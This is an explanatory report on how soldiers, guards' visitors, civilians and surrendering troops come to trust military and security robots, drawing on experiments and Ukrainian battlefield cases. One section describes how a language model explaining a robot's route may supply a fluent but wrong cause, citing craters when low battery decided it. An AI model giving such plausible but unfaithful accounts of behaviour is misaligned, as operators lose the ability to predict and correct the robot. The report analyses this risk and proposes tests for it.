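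Okamura and Yamada tested this approach in 2020, and the cues improved both trust and team performance, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025). A later system, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, estimates how likely the person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue. It shows the cue if the machine will probably succeed and the cue would make reliance more likely. This reduced the number of cues while still avoiding over- and under-reliance.

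A robot can also adapt its actions instead of what it tells people. In another experiment Warmsley and colleagues describe, a robot clearing a table learned to start with low-risk objects when a person's trust was low, and to move the riskier ones when trust was high.

Adaptive systems can misread behaviour. The Fort Carson operators may have driven by hand because the vehicles were slow in autonomous mode. If so, a system that concluded they trusted the vehicles too little would have kept prompting them to hand back control when they had good reason not to. A wrong estimate of the robot's ability is more dangerous, because the system could encourage people to rely on the robot just as it was about to fail.

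### Machines that assess their own competence

Warmsley and colleagues tried to improve that estimate, using an image classifier (software that labels pictures) rather than a robot. Such software usually produces a probability for each label, and developers often treat the highest one as its confidence. But these probabilities can be high even when the label is wrong, so the team trained a second neural network to predict whether the classifier's label was correct.

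Sixteen engineers and scientists from HRL Laboratories, the company that ran the study, took part in two rounds of eight. Each person labelled 50 pictures with each of two versions of the classifier, both of which were right 80% of the time. One version used the ordinary probabilities to decide when to ask for help, and the other used the second network. Participants had five seconds per picture to decide whether to take over.

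| First round, averages per 50 pictures | Ordinary probabilities | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels the person left alone (of 40) | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| Wrong labels the person left alone (of 10) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Final accuracy of the team | 90% | 95% |

When the classifier's self-assessment was better, people kept more of its correct labels and fewer of its wrong ones. Trust was also about 34% higher in this round and 52% higher in the second. The classifier's labels were no more accurate, but its requests for help were, so the system as a whole deserved more trust.

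The participants had advantages that few soldiers would have. All had experience with AI, and they could usually see for themselves whether a picture showed a ship or a horse. An operator looking at disturbed earth through a robot's camera may not know whether it hides a mine. The scoring also penalized taking over unnecessarily as much as leaving a wrong label alone, which would be unreasonable if an uncorrected error could destroy a vehicle.

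How the system adapted to people in the first round could also be dangerous in the field. It began by asking for help whenever its confidence was below 50%, and lowered this threshold by five percentage points each time the person refused. After four refusals the threshold could be 30%, so the system would not ask for help with a label in which it had 40% confidence. An operator who was too busy to answer four requests might therefore never receive the most important one.

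In the second round, another neural network predicted how much each participant trusted the classifier. Its predictions were close to the participants' own ratings, but one of its inputs was whether each label had been right, which is often unknown in the field.

Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially for complex machines in unfamiliar situations. A mine detector that learned to estimate its own accuracy on dry roads may report the same confidence on wet ones, where it misses more mines.

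### Explanations written by language models

A language model can answer an operator's questions about a robot in ordinary sentences, which a fixed display cannot do. But a fluent answer may not describe what caused the robot to act. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the robot's own estimates into sentence templates. If the robot reported 78% confidence, that was the probability it had used to reach its conclusion.

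A language model that receives only a record of the robot's actions has to infer the reasons for them. For example, the supply robot might leave the main track because its battery is low and the eastern path has fewer hills. If the video shows craters, the language model might produce the explanation that the robot was avoiding them. The operator will then expect the robot to use the main track once engineers have filled the craters, and will be surprised when it turns east again. Giving the language model access to the planning software's calculations would help, but its explanation could still omit the factor that decided the route.

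If a robot reports that it left the main track and turned east because of craters, developers can test that explanation by running the same mission in simulation without the craters. If the robot still turns east, the craters were not necessary for its decision, though they may have been one of several sufficient reasons. The developers could then restore the craters and give the robot a full battery. If it now stays on the main track, its explanation left out the battery charge, which also affected the decision.

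Asking operators whether they found an explanation helpful would not reveal this kind of error. Wang and colleagues' volunteers felt they understood a robot that had given them only percentages. A fluent explanation could also hide evidence that a plainer display would show. The Australian students could tell that the adviser had overlooked the rain because the rain symbol was missing from the graph. If a language model had produced a complete-sounding explanation that mentioned the rain even though the adviser had overlooked it, even a careful student would have had less reason to reject the advice.

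## Can training set trust at the right level?

An operator under fire has little time to judge a robot's explanation. Training lets crews learn beforehand when a robot tends to fail and how to respond. It can also set trust at the wrong level, as it did for the Patriot crews, who had practised trusting the system more than recognising its false alarms. The main experiment below used young adults from in and around a US university. Armies train far more people, but the figures they give are mostly numbers of courses and graduates.

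### An experiment with three kinds of training

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) had 30 teams fly a simulated drone and photograph ground targets. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who believed their pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a researcher in another room following a script (a Wizard of Oz study).

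The three communicated by text. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the location and any limits on speed and height. The pilot and photographer then agreed on settings, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. The team lost time whenever someone waited to be asked for information.

All the teams saw 30 minutes of slides and flew a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received each kind of training:

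| Training | Slides | Practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Controls, roles and the basic procedure | A researcher guided the team through its tasks |
| Coordination | Also showed what each teammate knew and encouraged sharing it | The pilot sent or requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60 |
| Calibration | Also warned that the pilot was unfinished, made mistakes and needed persistence | The pilot replied late, and the researcher told the team to resend the message because it might be malfunctioning |

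The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with two planned failures in each of the last four. Three of the eight failures affected the pilot's behaviour. In one, it kept requesting information the team had already sent. In another, it applied the wrong speed and height. In the third, a simulated cyberattack, it flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Four were equipment failures, such as a blank screen or a broken message channel. The analysis excluded the eighth, which combined both types.

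In Johnson and colleagues' study, teams given coordination training overcame more of the pilot's mistakes than control teams did (p = 0.024). Teams given calibration training, which warned them about the pilot's faults, did no better than control teams. Neither kind of training made a reliable difference to how well teams overcame equipment failures. The researchers had predicted that calibration training would help with the pilot's mistakes and coordination training with equipment failures.

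The coordination teams also photographed targets more efficiently than the control teams and shared more information without being asked. The researchers suggest that equipment failures required something these teams had not practised, such as sending a message through a different teammate. The benefit in handling the pilot's mistakes is promising, but the researchers had predicted a different benefit, and each group faced only 30 such mistakes in total.

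### Why steady trust may not be calibrated

After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale. The warned teams' ratings stayed about the same, and by the end they were higher than those of either other group. But an eight-item questionnaire on the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no reliable difference between the groups.

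Trust held up better with the warnings, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that the warnings appeared to calibrate it. But trust can hold up better without being better calibrated. The pilot had the same planned failures in every group, so the groups' different levels of trust cannot all have been right, and a five-point scale cannot show which was closest. The warnings were also meant to lower expectations at the start, but the paper reports a reliable difference between the groups only after the last mission.

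Suppose trainers tell a soldier that a robot completes 70% of its missions. If it completes 14 of the next 20, the soldier's trust should stay the same, because six failures match what the trainers said. If the enemy then starts jamming the robot's signals and it completes only 8 of the following 20, trust should fall. A soldier who dismisses the extra failures because "they warned us about this" will over-trust the robot, still expecting it to complete 70% of its missions when it is completing 40%.

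To distinguish the two, researchers could give warned teams either a good pilot or a bad one and check whether they trusted the good one more. They could also let participants take the controls themselves. Only the pilot could fly the drone in this experiment, so participants could either keep working with it or give up. Better-calibrated trust might have helped more if they had had another option.

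### Games, exercises and courses

Soldiers practicing in a game can see a robot fail many times without losing the robot. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a proposal by Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major. Each Marine would receive a robot with a removable AI unit, connect the unit to a game console and train it in a virtual world before returning it to the robot for live training or operations. Yurkovich's experiment on the idea was inconclusive.

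His proposal changes the robot as well as the person. A Marine who has shaped a robot's habits may predict it well, but whoever takes over the robot will inherit habits they have never seen. The Marine's expectations could also be wrong if the real robot slips in mud that the game didn't simulate.

Hendrickson (2019), in *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams*, also recommends training people together with their machines, so that people can predict how the machines will behave. She wants operators to hear regularly about a machine's shortcomings and to keep "a certain level of distrust". She argues for such training but offers no measurements of it. Operators also need to know which tasks and conditions to worry about, and general distrust doesn't help with that any more than general trust does.

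Soldiers can learn some of this detail through live practice. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Bell, a US officer whose brigade used ground robots for breaching (forcing a way through obstacles). He said that the robots did this well but needed to handle different terrain better to avoid getting stuck, and that his soldiers had to practise driving them. A driver who has got a robot stuck on a particular kind of slope has learned something that a briefing on its average reliability would leave out.

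Practice does not always raise trust, nor should it. The Fort Carson crews still gave their faulty vehicles low ratings after training.

The US Army has also created specialist courses. In 2024, its special operations forces planned to teach four classes of 24 students a year to use drones and ground robots, and graduates could then train others (Defense One, 2024). *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) reports that a newer course for "robotics and technology integrators" graduated its first class on 29 May 2026. These figures indicate how many instructors the Army may gain, but they don't measure how well those instructors' students will judge how far to trust a robot.

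### Ukraine's schools for ground-robot operators

The best-documented Ukrainian school for ground-robot operators belongs to the 3rd Assault Brigade, where an officer, Viktor Pavlov, began building it in January 2025. *Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade opens school for ground-based robot operators* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes a five-day course at the school's opening, covering supply and evacuation, engineering tasks and fire support. *3rd Separate Assault Brigade UGV Operator School* (Media Center Ukraine, 2025) reports an 11-day course for soldiers and a shorter one for civilians that left out military secrets.

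Students first encounter failure in a simulator. In an interview titled *UGV is expensive hardware, but compared to human life, it costs pennies*, Pavlov said that aerial drones attack the simulated vehicle and can destroy it if the student fails to hide it. Students can also practise in teams, with one driving and another flying a drone overhead. They then drive real robots from a dugout. They also learn to service the robots before and after every run and to repair what breaks. The school keeps burnt-out wrecks from the front to show students that robots are expendable.

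Pavlov described using an aerial drone as a relay when the signal is weak or lost, which gives the operator a backup link. He did not describe a separate lesson on jamming. The Russian military television channel Zvezda reported on a course about working under jamming in *Операторов наземных роботов под Владимиром научили работать в условиях РЭБ* (2026), though it has reason to show such training at its best. One operator said that if the robot's cameras fail, the crew can follow its movements with an aerial drone. Ukrainian developers also plan to include electronic warfare in a new family of simulators, according to InternetUA's *В Україні зʼявляться симулятори для підготовки операторів НРК* (2026).

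Pavlov accepts that his training range is much calmer than the front. For one week each month, the school's staff visit combat units and revise the course. This should help the lessons keep up with the war, though the revisions depend on what the units noticed and remembered.

The school trained about 1,200 people in its first year or so, including 257 soldiers who completed the advanced course, according to Koval (2026), in *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*. RBC-Ukraine's *Чому потрібні великі роботи та інженери* (2026) reports that the waiting list fell from eight months in 2025 to four by September 2026. State examiners test the graduates, but the state had still not paid the school for training them.

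Other soldiers learn at one of several private schools that Ukraine has certified, or through the defence ministry's phone app, which offers a course with 11 video lessons and a final exam. The ministry's *4,000 service members have started a course on ground robotic systems* gives a completion rate of 36%, compared with an average of 44% for the app's courses. The ministry takes the lower rate as a sign that the course is difficult, but does not say whether the people who finished can tell when a robot is likely to fail.

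The schools could find out by asking graduates to write down the chance of losing the robot before each mission, then comparing these forecasts with the actual losses. Pavlov told RBC-Ukraine in *Де небезпечно, там будуть роботи* (2026) that a robot survives five or six missions on average, depending on the operator's skill, the robot's preparation, the radio link and the enemy. If every mission were equally dangerous, units would lose a robot on about 17% to 20% of missions. Comparing how long trained and untrained operators' robots last on similar routes would test the operators' skill, not whether they trust the robots the right amount.

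### Meeting failures in safety

Good training would include staged failures, because many trainees would otherwise never see a serious one. If a robot's software had a 1 in 20 chance of making a serious mistake on each run, about 36% of trainees would see no such mistake in a course of 20 runs (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

If trainers stage ten failures in those 20 runs, however, trainees may conclude that the robot fails half the time. Practice failures may have had this effect in the robot-assisted delivery experiment. Trainers can reduce the risk by telling trainees how often each failure happens in the field and by using the staged failures to teach the warning signs, such as a picture that starts to freeze before the link drops.

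Johnson and colleagues' results support staging several kinds of failure. Their calibration training included only one late reply, and teams that experienced it handled the pilot's later mistakes no better than the control teams. The researchers also cite earlier work in which trainers prepared all-human teams for unfamiliar conditions by disrupting their normal coordination. It is less certain that this carries over to crews with robots, but it suggests that crews should be told the usual way of doing the job may fail and should also practise finding a new one.

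Crews should also practise passing on information early. An observer who sees a fresh crater could report it before the operator asks. Passing on information early was the only one of these elements that improved performance in the 2021 experiment.

### Practice at taking over

As robots drive further on their own, taking control of them is becoming harder to practise on the job. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a Ukrainian ground robot had driven almost 20 km with nobody steering. It followed a route that troops had scanned beforehand, while the crew watched for mines and Russian drones.

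At an assumed 10 km/h, that journey would take two hours, four times as long as Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display effectively. The robot would cover about 22 metres in the eight seconds an operator might need to look up, understand the problem and take the controls. An operator who has practised taking over will know how much warning they need, but one who has only driven by hand may overestimate how quickly they can step in, and so let the robot drive itself in places where they could not save it.

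Some drills should include situations in which taking over from the robot is the wrong choice. If every strange movement in training means that the robot is about to crash, trainees will learn to grab the controls whenever it surprises them. Instructors should count unnecessary takeovers as well as missed ones, and weigh each by the harm it would cause.

### Mission reviews that include the robot

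A review after a mission can correct trust while the details are fresh. The crew would compare what they expected with what happened, using the robot's record of its route, sensor readings, confidence and software version. Each person should write down their forecast before the mission, because people easily believe afterwards that they saw a failure coming.

The record also helps establish what failed. If a robot stops in a ditch after the operator overrode its planned route, the crew may blame the software. They would then trust the software too little and the operator too much.

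Reviews can also create over-trust if they leave out lost robots. Any record stored on board is lost with the robot. At the loss rate implied by Pavlov's estimate, roughly one mission in every five or six would be missing from the reviews, and those would be the worst ones. Transmitting the record during the mission would help, though jamming may cut it off just before the part the crew most needs.

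### Retraining after updates

Suppose a software update lowers a robot's success rate from 95% to 80%. In ten trial runs, the updated robot has about an 11% chance of succeeding every time, while an unchanged robot has a 40% chance of failing at least once. A unit therefore cannot rely on a few runs to tell whether an update has made its robot worse.

The developer should run many more tests, including the situations where the old version failed, and tell crews what changed. Crews can then spend their few runs on those changes. If only the obstacle detector is new, they do not need to relearn the radio, but they should not assume the robot will brake where it used to.

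A robot can also become less capable without a software update. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* reports that after Russian forces lost access to the Starlink satellite network, they could not operate their ground robots remotely and had to use handheld consoles, which brought the operators into the open. Retraining should therefore follow any important change in the communications link, the terrain or the enemy's methods, as well as in the software.

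Armies have begun to accommodate this. ArmyInform's *UAV pilot schools granted the right to train ground robotic systems specialists* (2025) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry now lets certified schools write retraining courses for ground-robot operators. The headline of Tucker (2026), *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, makes a similar point about the US Army. How much retraining improves calibration will depend on whether crews receive it before they next rely on the changed robot.

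### People whom training does not reach

Training helps operators, but the people most at risk may be meeting the robot for the first time. An army can partly solve this problem for wounded soldiers by letting every soldier ride on an evacuation robot during basic training and teaching them what to do if it stops halfway. They would not learn in a few minutes how likely the robot is to get through under fire, but they would already know how to board it if they were wounded.

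The objection is much stronger for civilians. Pavlov told RBC-Ukraine that some units had prepared missions to evacuate civilians by robot. His school does teach civilians, but mainly people who may join the army or work with robots, not villagers waiting for rescue. In their case, setting trust at the right level has to depend mostly on the operator's training, because the operator decides whether the robot is good enough to send.

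An operator with a loudspeaker or a radio could still give a passenger brief instructions. In the 2021 experiment, warnings about the pilot's faults made people's stated opinions of it steadier but didn't help them deal with its mistakes, which is a reason for the instructions to include what to do. "The robot may stop" might keep a passenger calm, but "If it stops, stay on board unless I tell you to get off" also tells them how to respond.

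## How do people respond to robots that guard, police, rescue or capture them?

Someone who meets a robot at a checkpoint or on a battlefield did not choose to, unlike a villager who agrees to board an evacuation robot. They have no training in dealing with it and often cannot tell who controls it. As Inbar and Meyer (2022) point out in *Politeness Counts*, bystanders may meet such a robot only occasionally, so they have little chance to correct a bad first impression. They have to judge it by how it looks and behaves, how it treats other people, and what they have heard about it.

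The experiments on guard robots used pictures, videos and simulations, often with online volunteers. The evidence from Ukraine comes mainly from army units, officials and manufacturers, who choose which footage to release, and none of it measures trust.

### A guard's manners

Inbar and Meyer ran four online experiments with US volunteers. In the first, 99 people looked at pictures of a muscular metal robot checking visitors at the entrance to an office building. The visitors were men and women aged about 20 or 70, and the robot spoke to them politely or rudely. On a five-point scale, participants found the polite robot less intimidating (3.31 against 4.27 for the rude one), fairer (3.20 against 2.41) and much friendlier (3.52 against 1.66). The visitor's age and sex made no reliable difference, and the researchers were surprised that participants did not judge the robot more harshly for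 being rude to an old woman.

In the second experiment, 118 people rated the politeness of six ways of asking to inspect a bag. The third experiment used four of these requests with 101 new participants, some of whom saw a human guard instead of the robot.

| What the guard said | Polite | Intimidating | Fair | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 4.62 | 2.49 | 3.80 | 4.03 |
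| "Stop. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 2.52 | 3.44 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| "Hello. Give me your bag for inspection." | 2.16 | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.81 |
| "Stop! Give me your bag for inspection." | 1.17 | 4.25 | 2.07 | 1.48 |

The greeting mattered about as much as the request. Ratings of the robot and the human guard did not differ reliably. In the fourth experiment, 213 people watched 12-second animations instead of pictures, and the results were similar. They also rated the polite guard's behaviour as far more appropriate (4.25 versus 2.11).

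Inbar and Meyer conclude that politeness is crucial to how people see peacekeeping robots, but the only behaviour they varied was the guard's wording. No guard searched the wrong person, turned away someone with a right to enter or used force, so participants had almost nothing else to judge fairness by. Each participant also saw both polite and rude guards, which made the contrast hard to miss. The questions were about participants' impressions of the guard, not whether they would trust it or hand over a bag.

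The researchers expect politeness to matter even more in real life, where people face a possible confrontation. It might, but a visible weapon could also make the choice of words seem unimportant.

Courtesy is worth having in a checkpoint robot, if only because it frightens people less. But like a friendly voice, it is a poor guide to whether the robot is trustworthy, because a greeting is easy to program and is no evidence that the robot can tell a gun from a laptop.

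### Armed robots in a virtual market

*Robot Peacekeepers*, published by HDIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes experiments from a three-year project funded by the US Air Force. Participants walked through a simulated market and bought an item from each of 18 stalls. Along the way, robots with nonlethal weapons stopped them and demanded that they give up personal items. The researchers recorded whether participants complied, how long they took to decide and how much they trusted each robot.

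| Year | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the robot's words stressed emotion, behaviour or thought, and whether its appeal was analytic or comparative |
| 2 | Whether its patrol orders were offensive or defensive, and whether it had lethal weapons as backup |
| 3 | Whether it looked human-like, machine-like or a mixture, and whether it carried a taser or pepper spray |

The first year's 153 participants came from the United States, China, Japan and Israel, and some were living abroad. The second and third years had 140 participants, none of them Israeli. American and Chinese participants generally complied most often, and Americans tended to trust the robots most.

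Most participants took longer to decide when the robot had lethal backup, had offensive orders, looked like a machine or carried pepper spray. Yet they trusted the robots with pepper spray more, so hesitation did not necessarily indicate distrust here, though it is a common sign of distrust in other experiments. They may have been weighing up the threat or just reading a longer message.

The national differences should be read cautiously because the groups were small. Dividing 153 people by four nationalities, and by whether they lived at home or abroad, leaves an average of about 19 in each group. The researchers also recruited through college classes, language schools, government laboratories and participants' acquaintances, and ran some sessions in cafés and churches, so differences that look cultural could have come from who took part and where.

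The participants also lost nothing of value by handing over a virtual possession, and virtual pepper spray could not hurt them. Their comments suggested that they took the task seriously, but the team still considered the limited realism a weakness. It began repeating the third year's experiment with a virtual-reality headset, which makes the robot seem closer, although refusing to comply is still not dangerous.

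### A robot that uses force

Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere studied what people think after seeing a guard robot use its weapon (*Trusting Robocop*, 2019). They showed 200 online participants a two-minute video of a robot at the entrance to a secure area. The robot checked two men's badges and let them through, but refused a third man, who looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again. The robot gave a final warning, then fired a high-intensity strobe light at him. He covered his eyes and retreated.

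The team deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did. Because there was no way to know how much trust the robot deserved, the result does not show which group judged it more accurately.

A larger experiment with 320 participants, *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), varied the robot's reliability and what it said about its intentions. Reliability affected how much people trusted the robot and how trustworthy they thought it was. Its stated intentions also affected how trustworthy it seemed. The effect of reliability is encouraging, but someone approaching a real gate has usually not seen the robot's earlier decisions.

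In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, a study of 340 online participants, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) found that people trusted a robot more when it was described as having benevolent intentions than when it was described as protecting itself. The stated intentions seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to carry them out. This makes sense, because a robot that only follows fixed rules has little opportunity to act on its intentions. But a robot can be described as benevolent even if nobody has tested its behaviour, so such descriptions can create over-trust as easily as they can correct under-trust.

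In both of these larger experiments, participants supported using the robot more in military settings than in public ones. They may have thought that a military base needs stronger protection, or that visitors to a base know the rules. They may also have thought that the robot was more likely to stop them personally on a shopping street than on a base. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how much the robot would be trusted by people who have to pass it at the gate of a base every day.

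People watching a video also have advantages that a real visitor does not. Gallimore and colleagues told participants beforehand what the robot's job was and what kind of weapon it carried, and let them replay the video as often as they liked. The confused man at the gate had seconds to understand what the robot was telling him to do. A video experiment cannot show whether people would hear the warning in a noisy crowd, understand it in a second language or freeze when the robot moved towards them.

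### Obeying without trusting

People may obey a guard robot out of fear as well as trust, just as the volunteers in the smoke and dormitory experiments had mixed motives.

If 90 out of 100 people hand over their bags to an armed robot, and 50 out of another 100 do so when the same robot is unarmed, the weapon accounts for about 40 of the 90. Some of the other 50 may have obeyed out of habit or politeness. An evaluator who knew only that 90% complied could mistake people's fear of the robot for trust.

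In the market experiments, people's behaviour correlated with their stated trust, which the researchers took as a sign that both measured trust. Many people could still have distrusted the robot and done what it demanded. HDIAC's article suggests that changing a robot's dialogue, duties and appearance may make people more likely to comply. The project did not test whether the robot's demands were justified, and whether people ought to comply depends on that.

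Fear does not always produce obedience either. In *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier study in which only half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. In another, by Agrawal and Williams, how aggressive the robot seemed had little influence on whether people followed its directions, but those who disobeyed felt it was less safe. Feeling unsafe may have been a cause of their refusal or a result of it. At a real checkpoint, a frightened driver might suddenly reverse, and an operator watching through a poor camera might mistake that for an attack.

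### Police robots and the communities they patrol

People have objected to police and security robots for reasons unrelated to how well the robots work, and public opposition has stopped some police robots, at least for a while. The New York Police Department cancelled its contract for a robot dog known as Digidog after a backlash over fears that it would become a surveillance drone on the ground. In 2023, the department announced that it would use robot dogs again. At LaGuardia airport, women passengers and security staff reportedly found patrol robots creepy, according to Marcu and colleagues.

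Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020 about their hopes and fears for security robots. None had knowingly met one, so the researchers showed them edited photographs of a security robot in an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. The robot was Knightscope's K5, a wheeled machine about 1.5 metres tall.

Participants thought such a robot might deter crime or bring help faster. Many would accept surveillance where they saw a real risk of crime, but they worried that facial recognition could identify people who had done nothing wrong. Some thought women would face less threat of violence from the robot than from a human guard. This might help explain why women trusted the robot more in Gallimore and colleagues' experiment, although Marcu and colleagues note that findings on gender conflict.

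Participants felt more uneasy when they could not tell what the robot was for, how much it decided by itself, who controlled it or what would happen to the data. They also worried about faults, hacking and discrimination. One participant said she would feel comfortable near the K5 because it looked "kind of expensive and well-made". A high price may indicate good engineering, but people cannot tell from it who will see the recordings.

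The sample had no Black participants and nobody over 64, and the researchers thought it probably had no undocumented immigrants. These are serious gaps in a study of policing, because the interviews took place during protests against police violence and racial injustice, and undocumented immigrants are among the people a border patrol robot would be most likely to stop.

People who have had bad experiences with the police may distrust a police robot however well it works. This is not necessarily under-trust, because whether the person it stops should trust it also depends on what officers will do with its pictures and whether anyone will be held responsible for a mistake. Proof that the robot recognises faces accurately might make such a person more afraid, as might proof that an armed robot aims accurately.

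### Civilians rescued by robots in Ukraine

In war, a civilian may have minutes to decide whether a robot has come to help. In April 2026, Ukrainian drone operators saw a 77-year-old woman walking among shell craters near the town of Lyman. They sent a ground robot covered with a blanket that read "Grandma, get on". The blanket was there to avoid frightening her, according to the 3rd Army Corps (quoted in Batiuk, 2026, *Ukrainian ground robot evacuates woman, 77, from grey zone*). She got on the robot, and drones guided three other civilians to an armoured vehicle.

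The woman had to believe that the message was sincere, that the robot would not explode and that whoever was driving could get her out. The blanket helped with the first but could do little about the other two. Someone who expects to die where she is can reasonably board a robot she hardly trusts, and this woman had expected to die. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) names her as Antonina Horuzha and repeats what she told the BBC: "I thought I'd lie among the trees and that would be it."

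News reports disagree about whether a person was driving the robot. Wilkins describes it as remotely guided, while Euronews' *Elderly woman rescued by autonomous robot near Ukraine frontline* (2026) calls it autonomous. Journalists had time to check and still disagree, so an exhausted woman on a shelled road would have little chance of knowing whether someone was controlling it.

The passengers in a May rescue were much better informed. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Carry a New Type of Payload* (2026), a woman in Lyman walked up to a robot on a supply run and asked for help. A neighbour had a shrapnel wound, and their party of four wanted to leave. The operators and the group agreed on a date, time, place and procedure. A four-wheeled robot then drove about 10 miles to collect them, and the operators gave instructions through a two-way voice link. The robot carried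 them to a river, where soldiers took them across by boat.

The civilians in May could ask questions, and they knew when and where to expect the robot. Strangers would have had difficulty imitating this with their own robot. The civilians had also chosen to approach a military robot before anyone told them it was safe. They may have recognised it as Ukrainian or decided that they had few other options.

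In September, another brigade sent a robot for civilians after a Russian drone hit their house. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* that soldiers walked the whole route to protect the civilians. A human escort is probably the clearest signal a robot's operators can give, but it exposes the soldiers to the danger the robot could have spared them.

None of these signals protects a passenger from enemy attack, so a robot sent by an honest operator can still be dangerous to board. Murdoch's *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (2026) describes how Russian drones and artillery have targeted evacuation robots. Military Times' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026) reports that the same class of robot carries ammunition, wounded soldiers and civilians, sometimes in the same week. A drone pilot who has seen one deliver shells may attack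 the next before noticing who is on it.

Some civilians have helped robots without needing anything from them. In October 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* that a resident had cleared obstacles out of a robot's way. In November, two cyclists used a rope to pull a combat robot out of the mud near the Russian border (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*). These civilians evidently did not fear the robots enough to stay away. But helping a robot is a sign of support for its army more than of confidence in the robot's abilities, and it could lead the enemy to treat the helper as a combatant.

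These cases are a tiny selection. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026 alone, and units have little reason to publish videos of civilians who hid from a robot or refused to board it.

### Signals that an enemy can copy

A rescue robot's friendly message is easy to copy. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of surviving if she walks, and a real rescue robot gets its passenger out alive 80% of the time. If she knows the robot is real, she should board it. But if one in ten robots with a friendly message is a trap that kills anyone who boards, her chance of surviving on board falls to 72%. If one in four is a trap, it falls to 60%, no better than walking. Real rescue robots might then go back empty. A false rumour about traps could have the same effect, because her decision depends on how common she believes they are.

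Operators could make deception harder by agreeing on a meeting place or password in advance, or by letting a civilian talk to someone she knows over the robot's radio. These methods take time and a working link. When an operator spots someone by chance on an open road, a blanket may be the best signal available.

### Surrendering to a robot

The best-documented surrender to a ground robot took place in Ukraine's Kharkiv region in July 2025. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a dugout with an aerial drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines. As a second robot approached, two surviving Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators flew a small drone down to them, and the men followed it to Ukrainian lines and lay on the ground.

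The men could understand the robot's purpose from the explosion without any trust. But they had to believe that someone was watching, could read the sign and would stop the second robot in time, and that their captors would not kill them. If the second robot was 20 metres away and moving at 5 km/h, for example, the operators had about 14 seconds to stop it. The men's beliefs could be weak, because staying in the dugout offered almost no chance of survival.

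Soldiers who surrender after a robot attacks may not know that it is a robot. *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a case near Huliaipole in which Russian soldiers heard a machine gun and surrendered. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. Because the Russians did not know they faced a robot, their surrender is not evidence of whether they trusted robots.

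In January 2026, three Russian soldiers took off their equipment and lay down beside an armed robot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the machine autonomous, but Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, says it was remotely operated. The difference could matter greatly to the soldiers, because a human operator can respond to a gesture that is new to the robot's software.

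Official counts suggest that surrenders to uncrewed systems have become common. Ukraine's defence minister reported more than 100 for the winter of 2026 (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*). In October, Kyiv said that an operation using robots dropped behind Russian lines had led to the capture of more than 250 soldiers, but CNN could not verify the claim (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). In a Ukrainian video, some prisoners said they had run out of supplies and eaten bark and grass, so hunger may explain their surrender better than the robots.

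The counts also leave out soldiers who died trying to surrender. Some of the danger comes from their own side. Khomenko describes a case where Russian commanders reportedly fired on one of their soldiers as he tried to surrender. A soldier might therefore trust the drone completely and still decide not to follow it across open ground.

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme used drones to help Russian soldiers surrender, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, and the armed forces released a video telling them in advance what to do. An army rarely prepares its opponents to deal with its machines. Such instructions can make a surrender easier to recognise, and by issuing them the army in effect promises to accept the surrender of soldiers who follow them.

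### The law on surrender and perfidy

The main treaty rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, explains that Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The person loses this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Killing or wounding a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

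The rule applies even when no human captor is present. It also covers the period before the person is in enemy hands, according to a legal commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network. That period can be long when a soldier has to follow a drone across a battlefield. If he runs for cover from Russian shells on the way, the drone's operator may think he is trying to escape.

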